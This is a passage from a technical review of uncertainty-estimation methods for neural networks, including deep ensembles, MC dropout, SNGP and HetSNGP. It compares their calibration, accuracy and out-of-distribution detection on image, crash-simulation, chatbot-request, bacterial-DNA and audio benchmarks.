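Saving snapshots reduces training compute but increases prediction compute. In Ashukha and colleagues' experiments, a snapshot took 40 epochs to train and an independent Wide ResNet took 300. Ten snapshots reached an NLL of 0.105 on CIFAR-10 after 400 epochs, while five independent networks reached 0.097 after 1,500. On average, snapshots and related methods matched deep ensembles on the CIFAR datasets with two to five times fewer epochs, but they needed many more sets of weights, so prediction took up to 25 times more compute.

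Test-time augmentation needs no extra training. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues averaged one ResNet-50's predictions over random crops and flips of each image. After temperature scaling, the averaged predictions had a log-likelihood close to that of a deep ensemble with as many members as crops, where every member received the same central crop. If that result held generally, there would be little reason to use MC dropout to get better probabilities on images similar to the training data.

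The benefit of test-time augmentation did not hold in a later test. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a software library for uncertainty methods, applied it to a vision transformer on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.1% and the Brier score rose from 0.27 to 0.49. Temperature scaling, which had fixed Ashukha and colleagues' augmented ensembles, cannot restore lost accuracy. The augmentation has to suit the network, so practitioners should check it on validation data first.

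The CIFAR-10 results of Ashukha and colleagues allow a rough comparison between an ensemble and a single larger network, although their experiments weren't designed to compare the two at equal computation. Ten standard ResNet-164s, with about 1.7 million weights each, have fewer than half as many weights in total as one Wide ResNet-28-10 and need about half as many multiplications per image. The ensemble had an NLL of 0.107, compared with 0.124 for the Wide ResNet. Their error rates were closer, at 3.50% and 3.70%. The ensemble therefore gave better probabilities with less computation, but it may not be faster, because each member has 164 layers to run in sequence. The result also comes from one dataset, and widening a network may not be the best use of extra computation.

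Researchers have also tried to run several ensemble members with the computing resources of one. Lafage and colleagues compared two of these designs with a deep ensemble of three vision transformers on ImageNet. A packed ensemble divides a network into narrow subnetworks that train in parallel. MIMO (multi-input, multi-output) trains one network to classify several images at once, then gives it several copies of the same image at test time.

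| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.7 | 0.71 | 0.780 | 0.908 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 82.2 | 0.65 | 0.788 | 0.921 |
| Packed ensemble | 79.2 | 0.78 | 0.764 | 0.898 |
| MIMO | 80.6 | 0.72 | 0.781 | 0.891 |

Only the deep ensemble clearly improved on a single network. The packed ensemble was worse on every measure, and MIMO was about equal except on far-OOD images, where it was worse. In a second experiment, on images of driving scenes, Lafage and colleagues added BatchEnsemble and Masksembles, which gives each member its own fixed dropout mask. Neither these two nor the packed ensemble and MIMO had a lower NLL than the single network's 0.18, while a deep ensemble of four reached 0.17. The packed ensemble had a quarter of the deep ensemble's weights, and Lafage and colleagues suspect that its subnetworks were too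 small. BatchEnsemble had an NLL of 0.24, perhaps because its members were nearly identical, like those Zamyatin and colleagues found.

### A crash simulation where the ensemble was overconfident

The evidence so far favors deep ensembles over MC dropout wherever the compute budget allows one, but an engineering example favors MC dropout. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained networks to replace a slow simulation of a car's bumper beam hitting a barrier. Each network takes the thicknesses of two steel parts and predicts how every point on the beam moves over 101 time steps. Chavare ran 90 simulations, trained on 85 and tested on the other five.

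The MC dropout network learned its dropout rates through concrete dropout, which replaces the on/off masks with values that vary smoothly between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust each layer's rate. Prediction error pushes the rates down, and an extra term in the loss pushes them toward 0.5. The 25 rates started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. Chavare presents this as removing a setting that engineers had to choose by hand, but they still have to choose the weight of the extra term.

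Because the output is a number rather than a class, Chavare measured uncertainty as the band within two standard deviations of the average prediction. Coverage is the share of time steps at which the simulated position of one chosen point falls inside this band, and it should be about 95%.

| | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Coverage | 100% | 42% |
| Average width of band | 14 mm | 8 mm |
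| Training runs | 1 | 10 |
| Passes per prediction | 50 | 10 |

The ensemble's 2.89% is the average of its members' separate errors, and their combined prediction cannot have a larger error than that. Nine members had errors of about 2.5%, while the tenth trained badly and had an error of 6.7%. On two of the test runs, the nine good members agreed closely and were wrong in the same direction, so coverage was only 5% and 6%. On the other three, coverage was between 65% and 67%, much of it because the bad member widened the band.

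MC dropout needed a tenth as many training runs as the ensemble. It trained in 2.6 hours on a T4 graphics processor, while the ensemble took about 10 hours on a much faster A100. But MC dropout made five times as many passes as the ensemble at prediction time.

Applying this result to classification would be a mistake. Each of Chavare's networks predicts a position without an uncertainty estimate, so the width of the ensemble's uncertainty band depends only on disagreement between members and is zero when they agree. Classifiers output probabilities, so a classification ensemble can still indicate uncertainty when its members agree completely, for example when they all have a confidence of 0.7. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues addressed the problem for regression in 2017 by having each network also predict a variance.

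Well-trained networks also learn almost the same function on this task because its 85 examples cover a smooth, two-input problem quite densely. Separately trained image classifiers can differ in many more ways because an image has thousands of pixel values. Chavare acknowledges that more varied designs might make the ensemble's members more diverse.

Five test runs are also very few, and neighboring time steps are so alike that the 505 individual comparisons carry little more information than five. Coverage of 100% may simply mean that the MC dropout bands were too wide. Chavare did not use separate data to rescale either method's bands, which would have been the equivalent of fitting a temperature. Multiplying the ensemble's bands by a constant might have corrected much of its overconfidence. The ensemble may have been better at telling easy runs from hard ones, since its two narrowest bands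 belonged to the two runs with the lowest errors, whereas MC dropout's narrowest band belonged to a run with an above-average error.

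## ImageNet and corrupted images: calibration under dataset shift

A classifier trained on clear photographs may later receive blurred, noisy or badly exposed ones. Under this kind of dataset shift, the classes stay the same but the classifier makes more mistakes. It stays calibrated only if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy. Google researchers tested this on ImageNet in 2019, before SNGP existed, and again in 2022 with SNGP. Lakshminarayanan, who co-wrote the deep ensemble and SNGP papers, took part in both studies.

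### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) compared a deterministic network, the same network with temperature scaling, MC dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks and several other Bayesian methods. It used a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and the 50-layer ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The study corrupted the test images in 16 ways at five strengths, giving 80 altered versions of each test set. MC dropout averaged 128 passes on these images, so too few passes can't explain its results.

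The researchers also used the Criteo data, 37 million records of online advertisements that users either clicked or ignored. They simulated shift by replacing values of categorical features, such as the code for the type of device, with random ones. A higher probability of replacement produced a stronger shift.

For every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew. On images, the methods had similarly low ECEs under weak corruption, but the ensemble had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy under strong corruption. The table gives the lower and upper quartiles of ECE across the altered versions of each test set.

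| Data | Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deterministic | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet | Deterministic | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
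| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet | MC dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |
| Criteo | Deterministic | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.385 |
| Criteo | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.391 |
| Criteo | MC dropout | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.373 |
| Criteo | Deep ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.366 |

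The ensemble's calibration advantage was largest on ImageNet, where its upper-quartile ECE was less than half that of any other method in the table. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was clearly the lowest only at the upper quartile, and both MC dropout and temperature scaling had a lower ECE at the lower quartile. On Criteo, the ensemble was no better calibrated than the deterministic network. It still had the best median Brier score on all three datasets.

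MC dropout's ImageNet results show that ECE alone can mislead. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the deterministic network's did, with a median ECE less than half as large, but its probabilities were worse overall as measured by Brier score (0.754 against 0.733) and median NLL (3.046 against 2.912). Ovadia and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the other datasets but not on ImageNet, so an unsuitable dropout rate may be partly responsible.

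### Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails

Temperature scaling divides the logits of every image by the same number, so a temperature fitted on clean images corrects only the overconfidence found there. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 gave the correct confidence of 0.88 for logits of 4 and 0. Now suppose that blur reduces the difference between the logits to 3 and the accuracy to 65%. The scaled confidence is 0.82, which is 0.17 too high. Scaling still helps, since the unscaled confidence would be 0.95, but matching the accuracy would take a temperature of about 4.8, which can't be fitted without labeled blurred images.

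On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered ECE by 0.026 at the lower quartile, 0.030 at the median and 0.035 at the upper quartile. The deterministic network's ECE almost tripled from the lower to the upper quartile, so temperature scaling left most of the increase uncorrected. An ensemble can adapt better because its members tend to disagree more on heavily corrupted images, which lowers their averaged confidence.

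On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse. The fitted temperature T was almost certainly below 1, which raises confidence. This follows from the rise in median NLL from 0.788 to 0.829. For a fixed set of predictions, NLL is a convex function of 1/T. It equals the network's original NLL at 1/T = 1, and ln 2 = 0.693 at 1/T = 0, where both classes get a probability of 0.5. Between those points it cannot exceed the larger value, here 0.788, so 1/T must have been above 1. The network had made only one pass through its training data, which may have left it underconfident on clean records. Temperature scaling corrected this but made the network more overconfident on altered records.

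### Ensemble size and the limits of the benchmark

Ensembles of five networks provided most of the benefit. Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10, and the Brier score under increasing blur kept improving, but only slowly after the fifth network. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet.

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this, the researchers doubled the number of filters in each layer of the deterministic and MC dropout networks on CIFAR-10. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. Size is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the wider networks had only about four times as many weights as the originals.

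The methods ranked differently on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight, was the best method there under shift. The researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet, and it failed on the advertising data. They concluded that MNIST is a poor guide to how methods rank on other datasets.

They also classified messages from ten online newsgroups with a small recurrent network, and the ensemble again did best. Their "shifted" messages came from ten other newsgroups, for which the network had no classes, so this experiment tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs more than calibration under dataset shift. Temperature scaling barely increased uncertainty on those messages.

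### The 2022 ImageNet test

The 2019 study included a Gaussian-process output layer, but a different kind from SNGP's. On CIFAR-10 it did no better than dropout or variational inference applied only to the last layer, and Ovadia and colleagues found such layers hard to train with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The 2022 study therefore also tested whether SNGP's approximations work at this scale.

Liu and colleagues followed the 2019 procedure and used ResNet-50 for every method. MC dropout averaged ten passes and each ensemble had ten networks.

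| Method | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | ECE | ECE, corrupted | NLL | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 76.2 | 40.5 | 0.032 | 0.103 | 0.939 | 3.21 |
| MC dropout | 76.6 | 42.4 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.919 | 2.96 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9 | 44.9 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.857 | 2.82 |
| Spectral normalization only | 76.4 | 40.6 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.96 | 3.14 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 76.0 | 41.3 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.93 | 3.06 |
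| SNGP | 76.1 | 41.1 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| SNGP ensemble | 78.1 | 44.9 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.851 | 2.77 |

SNGP was as well calibrated as the deep ensemble but less accurate. Of 1,000 corrupted images, the ensemble would classify 449 correctly and SNGP 411. Both methods' confidence was off by a similar amount on average, so a user could trust their predicted probabilities about equally. The ensemble's higher accuracy is reflected in its lower NLL on both clean and corrupted images, but it needs ten forward passes instead of one.

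MC dropout was more accurate than SNGP and had a lower NLL on both clean and corrupted images. SNGP was better calibrated on clean images and about equally calibrated on corrupted ones, so its main advantage over MC dropout in this test is speed. MC dropout had a lower NLL than the deterministic network here, but a higher one on corrupted ImageNet in the 2019 study. Both studies used the same architecture, so the benefit of MC dropout seems to depend on how researchers set it up.

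The small differences in accuracy are hard to judge because the unit of the reported spread is unclear. The paper gives every clean-image accuracy a spread of 0.01 across ten seeds. If this is in percentage points, retraining changed the number of correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 test images by only about five, which is implausibly few. If it is a fraction, the spread is one percentage point, and the four single-network methods in the table (all but MC dropout and the ensembles) can't be told apart by their accuracy on clean images.

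As on CIFAR in 2022, most of SNGP's improvement came from the Gaussian-process layer, which by itself reduced ECE on corrupted images from 0.103 to 0.049. Adding spectral normalization reduced it to 0.045, a difference well within SNGP's spread of 0.012. Spectral normalization alone more than doubled ECE on clean images, to 0.079, but lowered it on corrupted ones. This would make sense if spectral normalization left the network underconfident. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so an underconfident network can become better calibrated as its accuracy falls.

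### How far SNGP's tuned amplitude explains its calibration

As on CIFAR, Liu and colleagues fitted SNGP's kernel amplitude σ, which acts much like a temperature, on held-out data. They don't describe fitting a temperature for the deterministic network, MC dropout or the deep ensemble.

Unlike a temperature, the amplitude affects some images more than others. Suppose the variance is 1 for a clean image and 4 for a corrupted one. With λ = 0.393, the mean-field formula divides their logits by 1.18 and 1.60. If a larger amplitude makes both variances four times as large, the divisors become 1.60 and 2.70. Temperature scaling would have to use the same divisor for both images. SNGP's ECE on corrupted images therefore reflects both a general reduction in confidence, which any method could get from a temperature, and an extra reduction for images far from the training data.

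The amplitude of 1 chosen for ImageNet may lower confidence considerably, although it looks like an untouched default. Its effect depends on how the software computes the inverse covariance matrix. On CIFAR the software summed the contributions of all training images, but on ImageNet it kept a running average over batches. The paper's settings imply batches of 256 images, so this average settles near the sum for one batch, about one five-thousandth of the sum over all 1.28 million training images. The resulting variance can be thousands of times larger than the full sum would give.

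In the 2019 study, temperature scaling lowered the deterministic network's median ECE on corrupted ImageNet from 0.102 to 0.072, a drop of 0.030. In the 2022 study, SNGP's ECE was 0.058 lower than the deterministic network's. As a rough estimate, temperature scaling might account for about half of SNGP's improvement, and the rest would have to come from the varying divisor or from other effects of the Gaussian-process layer. The estimate assumes that the two studies' networks would respond similarly to temperature scaling, and it compares a 2019 median with a 2022 figure that may summarize the corruptions differently.

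The 2022 comparison suggests that SNGP with a fitted amplitude is about as well calibrated as an ensemble without a fitted temperature, but it doesn't show that SNGP would still match the ensemble if both were tuned the same way. The ensemble would still be more accurate, because temperature scaling cannot change a predicted class. It should also keep its lower NLL on clean images, since a temperature fitted to minimize NLL on similar images should reduce the ensemble's NLL or leave it about the same.

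### Why an ensemble of calibrated networks is underconfident

The SNGP ensemble had the best accuracy and NLL on clean images, yet its ECE there was 0.039, three times that of a single SNGP network. Averaging can cause this even if nothing is wrong with any member. For each image, let c be the class with the largest average probability over the M members. Then

ensemble confidence = (1/M) × [p₁(c | x) + … + p_M(c | x)] ≤ (1/M) × [max p₁ + … + max p_M] = average member confidence

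because no member can give class c more than its own largest probability. Averaged over the test images, this gives

ensemble confidence ≤ members' confidence = members' accuracy ≤ ensemble accuracy

The equality holds if the members are calibrated, and the last step holds whenever averaging does not reduce accuracy. Averaging cannot raise confidence, so any gain in accuracy makes the ensemble underconfident. ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so an ensemble of perfectly calibrated members has an ECE at least as large as its gain in accuracy.

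For example, suppose three networks each classify images into two classes with a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 80%, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 52% of images, with an average confidence of 0.8. On the other 48% they split two to one, and the average confidence in the majority's class is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. The ensemble's average confidence over all images is 0.704, but its accuracy is 89.6%, so its ECE is 0.192. Real networks share many of their mistakes, so combining them raises accuracy and lowers confidence by less than in this example.

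The published ImageNet figures imply that the SNGP ensemble was underconfident. A single SNGP network was 76.1% accurate with an ECE of 0.013, so its average confidence was at most 77.4%. If the ensemble's members were similar, its average confidence was also at most 77.4%, while its accuracy was 78.1%, a gap of at least 0.7 percentage points. Ensembling ordinary networks improved ECE from 0.032 to 0.017, probably because the individual networks were overconfident and averaging had to remove that excess before it could make the ensemble underconfident.

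Liu and colleagues saw a similar result on bacterial DNA, where combining SNGP networks raised accuracy from 85.7% to 88.2% but also raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.049. On CIFAR, however, SNGP ensembles were better calibrated than single SNGP networks. One difference is that the appendix lists separately fitted amplitudes for the CIFAR ensembles but only one amplitude each for ImageNet and the DNA data, which suggests that the researchers reused the single network's amplitude for those two ensembles.

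Engineers can correct this by calibrating after averaging. They can fit one temperature to the logarithms of the averaged probabilities, as Mattei and Loureiro describe, or refit SNGP's amplitude for the whole ensemble. Calibrating each member separately doesn't help, because the problem arises even when every member is calibrated. In the example with three networks, a temperature of one third raises the confidence of 0.8 to 0.985 and that of 0.6 to 0.77, and lowers the ECE from 0.192 to 0.014. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a safeguard for small samples, which would prevent this correction.

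Raising confidence in this way can do harm under dataset shift, as it did on the advertising data. A temperature below 1, fitted on clean images, also makes the ensemble more confident on corrupted images, where it may already be overconfident. Anyone who expects corrupted inputs should therefore check the recalibrated ensemble on them before using it.

### HetSNGP: adding label noise

SNGP's variance is meant to reflect how far an image is from the training data. A prediction can also be uncertain because the image's label is unreliable, even if the training set contains many similar images. For example, ImageNet has classes for about 100 dog breeds, and the people who labeled the photographs often found the breeds hard to tell apart. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) combines SNGP with a model of label noise in a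 method called HetSNGP. The name is short for heteroscedastic SNGP, and "heteroscedastic" describes noise whose size varies between inputs.

For each image, the Gaussian process produces an uncertain logit for every class. HetSNGP then adds random noise to the logits, with a covariance matrix that the network computes from the image's features. This matrix can represent that labelers confuse two breeds with each other more often than they confuse either with a truck. In the underlying model, the label is the class with the largest noisy logit. The software replaces this choice with a softmax and averages the probabilities over many random draws. All the draws can use the same pass through the hidden layers.

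A full covariance matrix has one row and one column per class. Fortuin and colleagues also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has 21,843 classes, so the full matrix would have 477 million entries per image. They instead approximate it with a matrix that has one row per class and only a few columns, plus a separate noise term for each class.

The HetSNGP paper reports that HetSNGP generally kept SNGP's performance on unfamiliar data and the label-noise model's performance on familiar data. It did better than both on some difficult test sets, including corrupted CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images and ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. HetSNGP also helped networks trained on ImageNet-21k to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. The paper calls all of these tests out-of-distribution, and its definition of the term includes altered images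 of known classes, such as cartoons of cats for a network trained on photographs of cats. Improvements on such images concern accuracy and calibration under dataset shift, and do not show that HetSNGP is better at detecting images from unknown classes.

The researchers expect HetSNGP to help most when inputs are unlike the training data and some classes have noisier labels than others. On familiar inputs with equally noisy labels, modeling both kinds of uncertainty may not help. HetSNGP also has its own softmax temperature, so a fair comparison would fit one for the other methods too. Three of the researchers, including Liu, had worked on SNGP, so HetSNGP's results are not an independent test of SNGP.

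HetSNGP trains only one set of hidden weights, so it cannot measure how much its predictions would change with a different random start. Fortuin and colleagues therefore also trained an ensemble of HetSNGP networks and report that it did better than the other ensembles they tested.

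## Text, DNA and sound: inputs from classes never seen in training

A classifier can still label a blurred photograph of a dog correctly, but none of its labels fits an input from a class never seen in training, so the best it can do is flag that input. The SNGP researchers tested this kind of detection on chatbot requests and bacterial DNA, and a separate group tested it on sound recordings.

### Chatbot requests

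CLINC contains 150 example requests for each of 150 chatbot services, and out-of-scope requests that fit none of the services. Liu and colleagues took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it on the in-scope requests only. MC dropout used ten passes, the ensemble had ten networks, and every result is an average over ten random seeds.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL | AUROC | AUPR |
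|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 96.5 | 0.024 | 3.559 | 0.897 | 0.757 |
| MC dropout | 96.1 | 0.021 | 1.658 | 0.938 | 0.799 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.5 | 0.013 | 1.062 | 0.964 | 0.862 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4 | 0.037 | 3.565 | 0.922 | 0.733 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.9 | 0.075 | 3.594 | 0.941 | 0.831 |
| SNGP | 96.6 | 0.014 | 1.218 | 0.969 | 0.880 |
| SNGP ensemble | 97.4 | 0.009 | 0.918 | 0.973 | 0.910 |

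All three methods detect out-of-scope requests better than the deterministic network, by margins well above the reported spread of about 0.01 to 0.02. The ensemble is also more accurate than SNGP by 0.9 percentage points, many times the spread in accuracy, which is at most 0.05 for either method.

SNGP's lead over the ensemble in detection is less certain, because the papers do not define the spread. If it is the standard deviation across ten runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.0045. The AUROC gap of 0.005 is then about one standard error and could easily be chance, while the AUPR gap of 0.018 is about four standard errors and probably isn't chance. If the spread is already a standard error, neither gap is convincing. The data suggest that one SNGP network detects out-of-scope requests about as well as ten ordinary networks.

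### When AUROC and AUPR disagree

Adding spectral normalization alone raised AUROC from 0.897 to 0.922 but lowered AUPR from 0.757 to 0.733. Both changes are close to the spread in size, so they may be partly chance, but the two measures can move in opposite directions even without noise.

Suppose two of ten requests are out of scope, and two detectors each rank all ten from most to least uncertain. Detector A puts the out-of-scope requests in places 1 and 6. It correctly orders 12 of the 16 pairs of one out-of-scope and one in-scope request, so its AUROC is 0.75, and its AUPR is (1/1 + 2/6)/2 = 0.67. Detector B puts them in places 2 and 4. It orders 13 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is higher, at 0.81, but its AUPR is lower, at (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.50.

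AUPR falls because an in-scope request now ranks first, and AUPR gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The CLINC results must use out-of-scope requests as the positive class. In-scope requests make up 82% of the standard test set, so if they were the positives, a random score would have an AUPR of 0.82, higher than the deterministic network's 0.757.

Lower accuracy may explain the CLINC result, since accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points with spectral normalization alone. Networks tend to assign high uncertainty to requests they misclassify, so more mistakes would put more in-scope requests among the most uncertain. An operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms would be worse off with this network, despite its higher AUROC.

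### ECE on requests that have no correct class

Liu and colleagues report measuring accuracy on in-scope requests, but ECE on in-scope and out-of-scope requests together. They do not explain how they scored out-of-scope requests. If they made the natural choice and counted every prediction on these requests as wrong, a calibrated confidence would be 0. A softmax over 150 classes cannot produce that, since its lowest possible confidence is 1/150.

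The published ECE values look too low for this method. CLINC's standard test set has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests. If the deterministic network's average confidence is 0.98 on in-scope requests and 0.70 on out-of-scope ones, its average over the whole set is 0.93. Its accuracy is 79%, because it gets every out-of-scope request wrong. ECE would then be at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, 0.14, about six times the published 0.024.

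If the network's average confidence on in-scope requests equaled its accuracy there, an ECE of 0.024 would require an average confidence of at most 0.13 on out-of-scope requests. Confidence that low should make those requests very easy to detect, but the AUROC is only 0.897. The ECE figures therefore probably cover only in-scope requests, or treat out-of-scope requests in a way the papers don't describe. They are weak evidence about whether any method's confidence is sensible on unfamiliar requests.

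The NLL figures have the opposite problem. Guessing evenly among 150 classes gives an NLL of 5.0, so 3.559 is very high for a network that is right 96.5% of the time. If this figure covered only in-scope requests, nearly all of it would have to come from the 3.5% that the network got wrong. Each mistake would contribute about 100 on average, which corresponds to a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ for the true class. More likely, the software also scored out-of-scope requests against some arbitrary class, though the papers do not confirm this. A high NLL would then mainly reflect high confidence on requests the network should have rejected, and SNGP's 1.218 would be a real improvement.

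### How far the CLINC result can be trusted

Every BERT network in the experiment appears to have started from the same published weights, whereas each network in a full deep ensemble starts from its own random weights. The ensemble's members can therefore differ only through later training, for example in the starting weights of the new output layer. Their predictions still differed enough to raise accuracy by a percentage point and AUROC by 0.067. Networks pretrained separately might differ more, but that would mean running pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage, ten times.

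Spectral normalization also covered much less of BERT than of the image networks. BERT summarizes a sentence as one list of features and passes it through a layer called the pooler before the output layer. Liu and colleagues normalized only the pooler, with a bound of 0.95. They left the other layers alone because they found that pretraining already preserves distances well and that further constraints might do harm.

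The distance-preservation theorem does not cover the pooler, because it applies to blocks that add a correction to their input, and the pooler replaces its input. A bound below 1 stops distances from growing, but the layer can still map different requests to the same features. The theory therefore doesn't explain why adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian-process layer cut NLL from 3.594 to 1.218 and ECE from 0.075 to 0.014.

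This improvement resembles the result of the 2020 CIFAR ablation, in which the two components also seemed to depend on each other. That pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the CIFAR experiments in 2022. They do not seem to have repeated the CLINC experiment, since the 2022 paper gives the same ECE, NLL and AUPR figures as the 2020 one. The two papers therefore provide only one CLINC result, and its ablation has not been checked in the same way.

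The 2022 paper also describes the method differently, replacing the sampled logits with the mean-field formula and the Dempster–Shafer score with ordinary confidence, as it does for CIFAR. The figures are identical, so at least one description is very probably wrong. On CIFAR, switching between the Dempster–Shafer score and ordinary confidence changed SNGP's AUROC by up to 0.048, almost ten times the gap between SNGP and the ensemble on CLINC.

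Training length is another possible confounder. SNGP trained for 40 epochs, compared with 150 for what the appendix calls the original BERT model. If the baselines also trained for 150 epochs, part of SNGP's advantage could come from its shorter training, which left less time for it to become overconfident.

Repeating the comparison requires software that includes SNGP. Lafage and colleagues left Gaussian-process methods out of their 2025 library because these methods are hard to scale to larger models, a problem that SNGP's random features are meant to solve. Lightning-UQ-Box, another library in their survey, includes SNGP.

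### Bacterial DNA

A laboratory can identify bacteria in a sample by reading and classifying fragments of DNA, but many fragments come from species that nobody has studied. Liu and colleagues put the share at roughly 60 to 80% in real data. They train a network on 10 classes of bacteria and test whether it can detect 60 others. They split the classes by year of discovery, so that the unseen classes are ones discovered later, as they would be in real use.

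The network had one convolutional layer with 2,000 filters, a pooling step, a dense layer with 2,000 units and an output layer. The ensemble had five members here instead of ten. The detection test used 100,000 fragments from unknown classes and the same number from known ones, so a random score has an AUPR of 0.50.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 84.4 | 0.049 | 0.487 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
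| MC dropout | 84.2 | 0.033 | 0.480 | 0.641 | 0.609 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.2 | 0.014 | 0.373 | 0.671 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalization only | 85.6 | 0.025 | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.625 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 85.2 | 0.041 | 0.457 | 0.654 | 0.629 |
| SNGP | 85.7 | 0.019 | 0.417 | 0.672 | 0.637 |
| SNGP ensemble | 88.2 | 0.049 | 0.357 | 0.687 | 0.656 |

SNGP and the deep ensemble detect unknown bacteria equally well, within the spread of about 0.01, but the ensemble classifies known bacteria better. MC dropout improves calibration but not detection, possibly because its low dropout rate of 0.1, applied at a single point in the network, left its passes too similar.

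Spectral normalization alone provides most of SNGP's improvement in accuracy, ECE and NLL here, and just over half of the improvement in AUROC. It contributed a smaller share in the 2022 image results. Limiting the weights may have reduced overfitting, which would also explain the higher accuracy. The gains can't come from distance preservation in the theorem's sense, because the network has no residual blocks and the bound was a loose 10.

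The Gaussian process's variance probably contributed little to SNGP's better detection. The researchers chose the kernel amplitude σ by NLL on validation data, which gave 0.001. By the paper's formulas, the variance far from the training data is then about σ², or 0.000001, which is too small to change any predicted probability noticeably. Unless the software scales the variance differently, the improvement must come from SNGP's features and logits. Tuning on known classes can lead to this because being uncertain about unknown classes doesn't improve the NLL on that data.

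### What an AUROC of 0.67 means in use

A laboratory has to choose a threshold, usually by deciding how many false alarms it can accept. AUROC alone does not determine how many unknown fragments that threshold catches, but a simple assumption gives an estimate. If the uncertainty scores of known and unknown inputs follow normal curves of equal width, then

share caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate))

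where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

| Task and method | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, deterministic | 0.640 | 13% | 22% | 37% |
| DNA, SNGP | 0.672 | 16% | 26% | 42% |
| DNA, SNGP ensemble | 0.687 | 17% | 28% | 44% |
| CLINC, deterministic | 0.897 | 56% | 69% | 83% |
| CLINC, SNGP | 0.969 | 84% | 91% | 96% |

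For DNA, these estimates are probably slightly optimistic at low false-alarm rates. With equal numbers of known and unknown fragments, the same assumption implies an AUPR of about 0.63 for the deterministic network, which is higher than the published 0.609.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 fragments, 700 of them from unknown bacteria, and the laboratory accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%. SNGP flags about 180 unknown fragments and 30 known ones. Of the remaining 790, 520 are unknown, and the classifier assigns each of these to one of the ten known classes. About 66% of the accepted results are therefore wrong, even if the classifier labels every known fragment correctly. The share is 67% with the deterministic network, 65% with the SNGP ensemble and 70% if the laboratory flags nothing.

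None of these methods is good enough to screen real samples, so the choice between them hardly matters there. It matters more on CLINC. If a chatbot wrongly rejects 10% of valid requests, replacing the deterministic network with SNGP reduces the share of out-of-scope requests it misses from about 31% to 9%.

### Environmental sounds and music

SNGP also did well when tested by researchers who had not developed it. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Deep Audio Classifiers*, Ye, Si and colleagues (2022) compared all four methods on ESC-50 (2,000 recordings of 50 kinds of environmental sound) and GTZAN (1,000 music clips in 10 genres). They turned each recording into an image of its frequencies over time and classified it with three standard image architectures. MC dropout used ten passes and the ensemble had five networks. The researchers tested OOD detection by measuring how well networks trained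 on ESC-50 flagged music as unfamiliar.

| AUROC, music as OOD | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.713 |
| MC dropout | 0.834 | 0.878 | 0.724 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.733 |
| SNGP | 0.849 | 0.928 | 0.788 |

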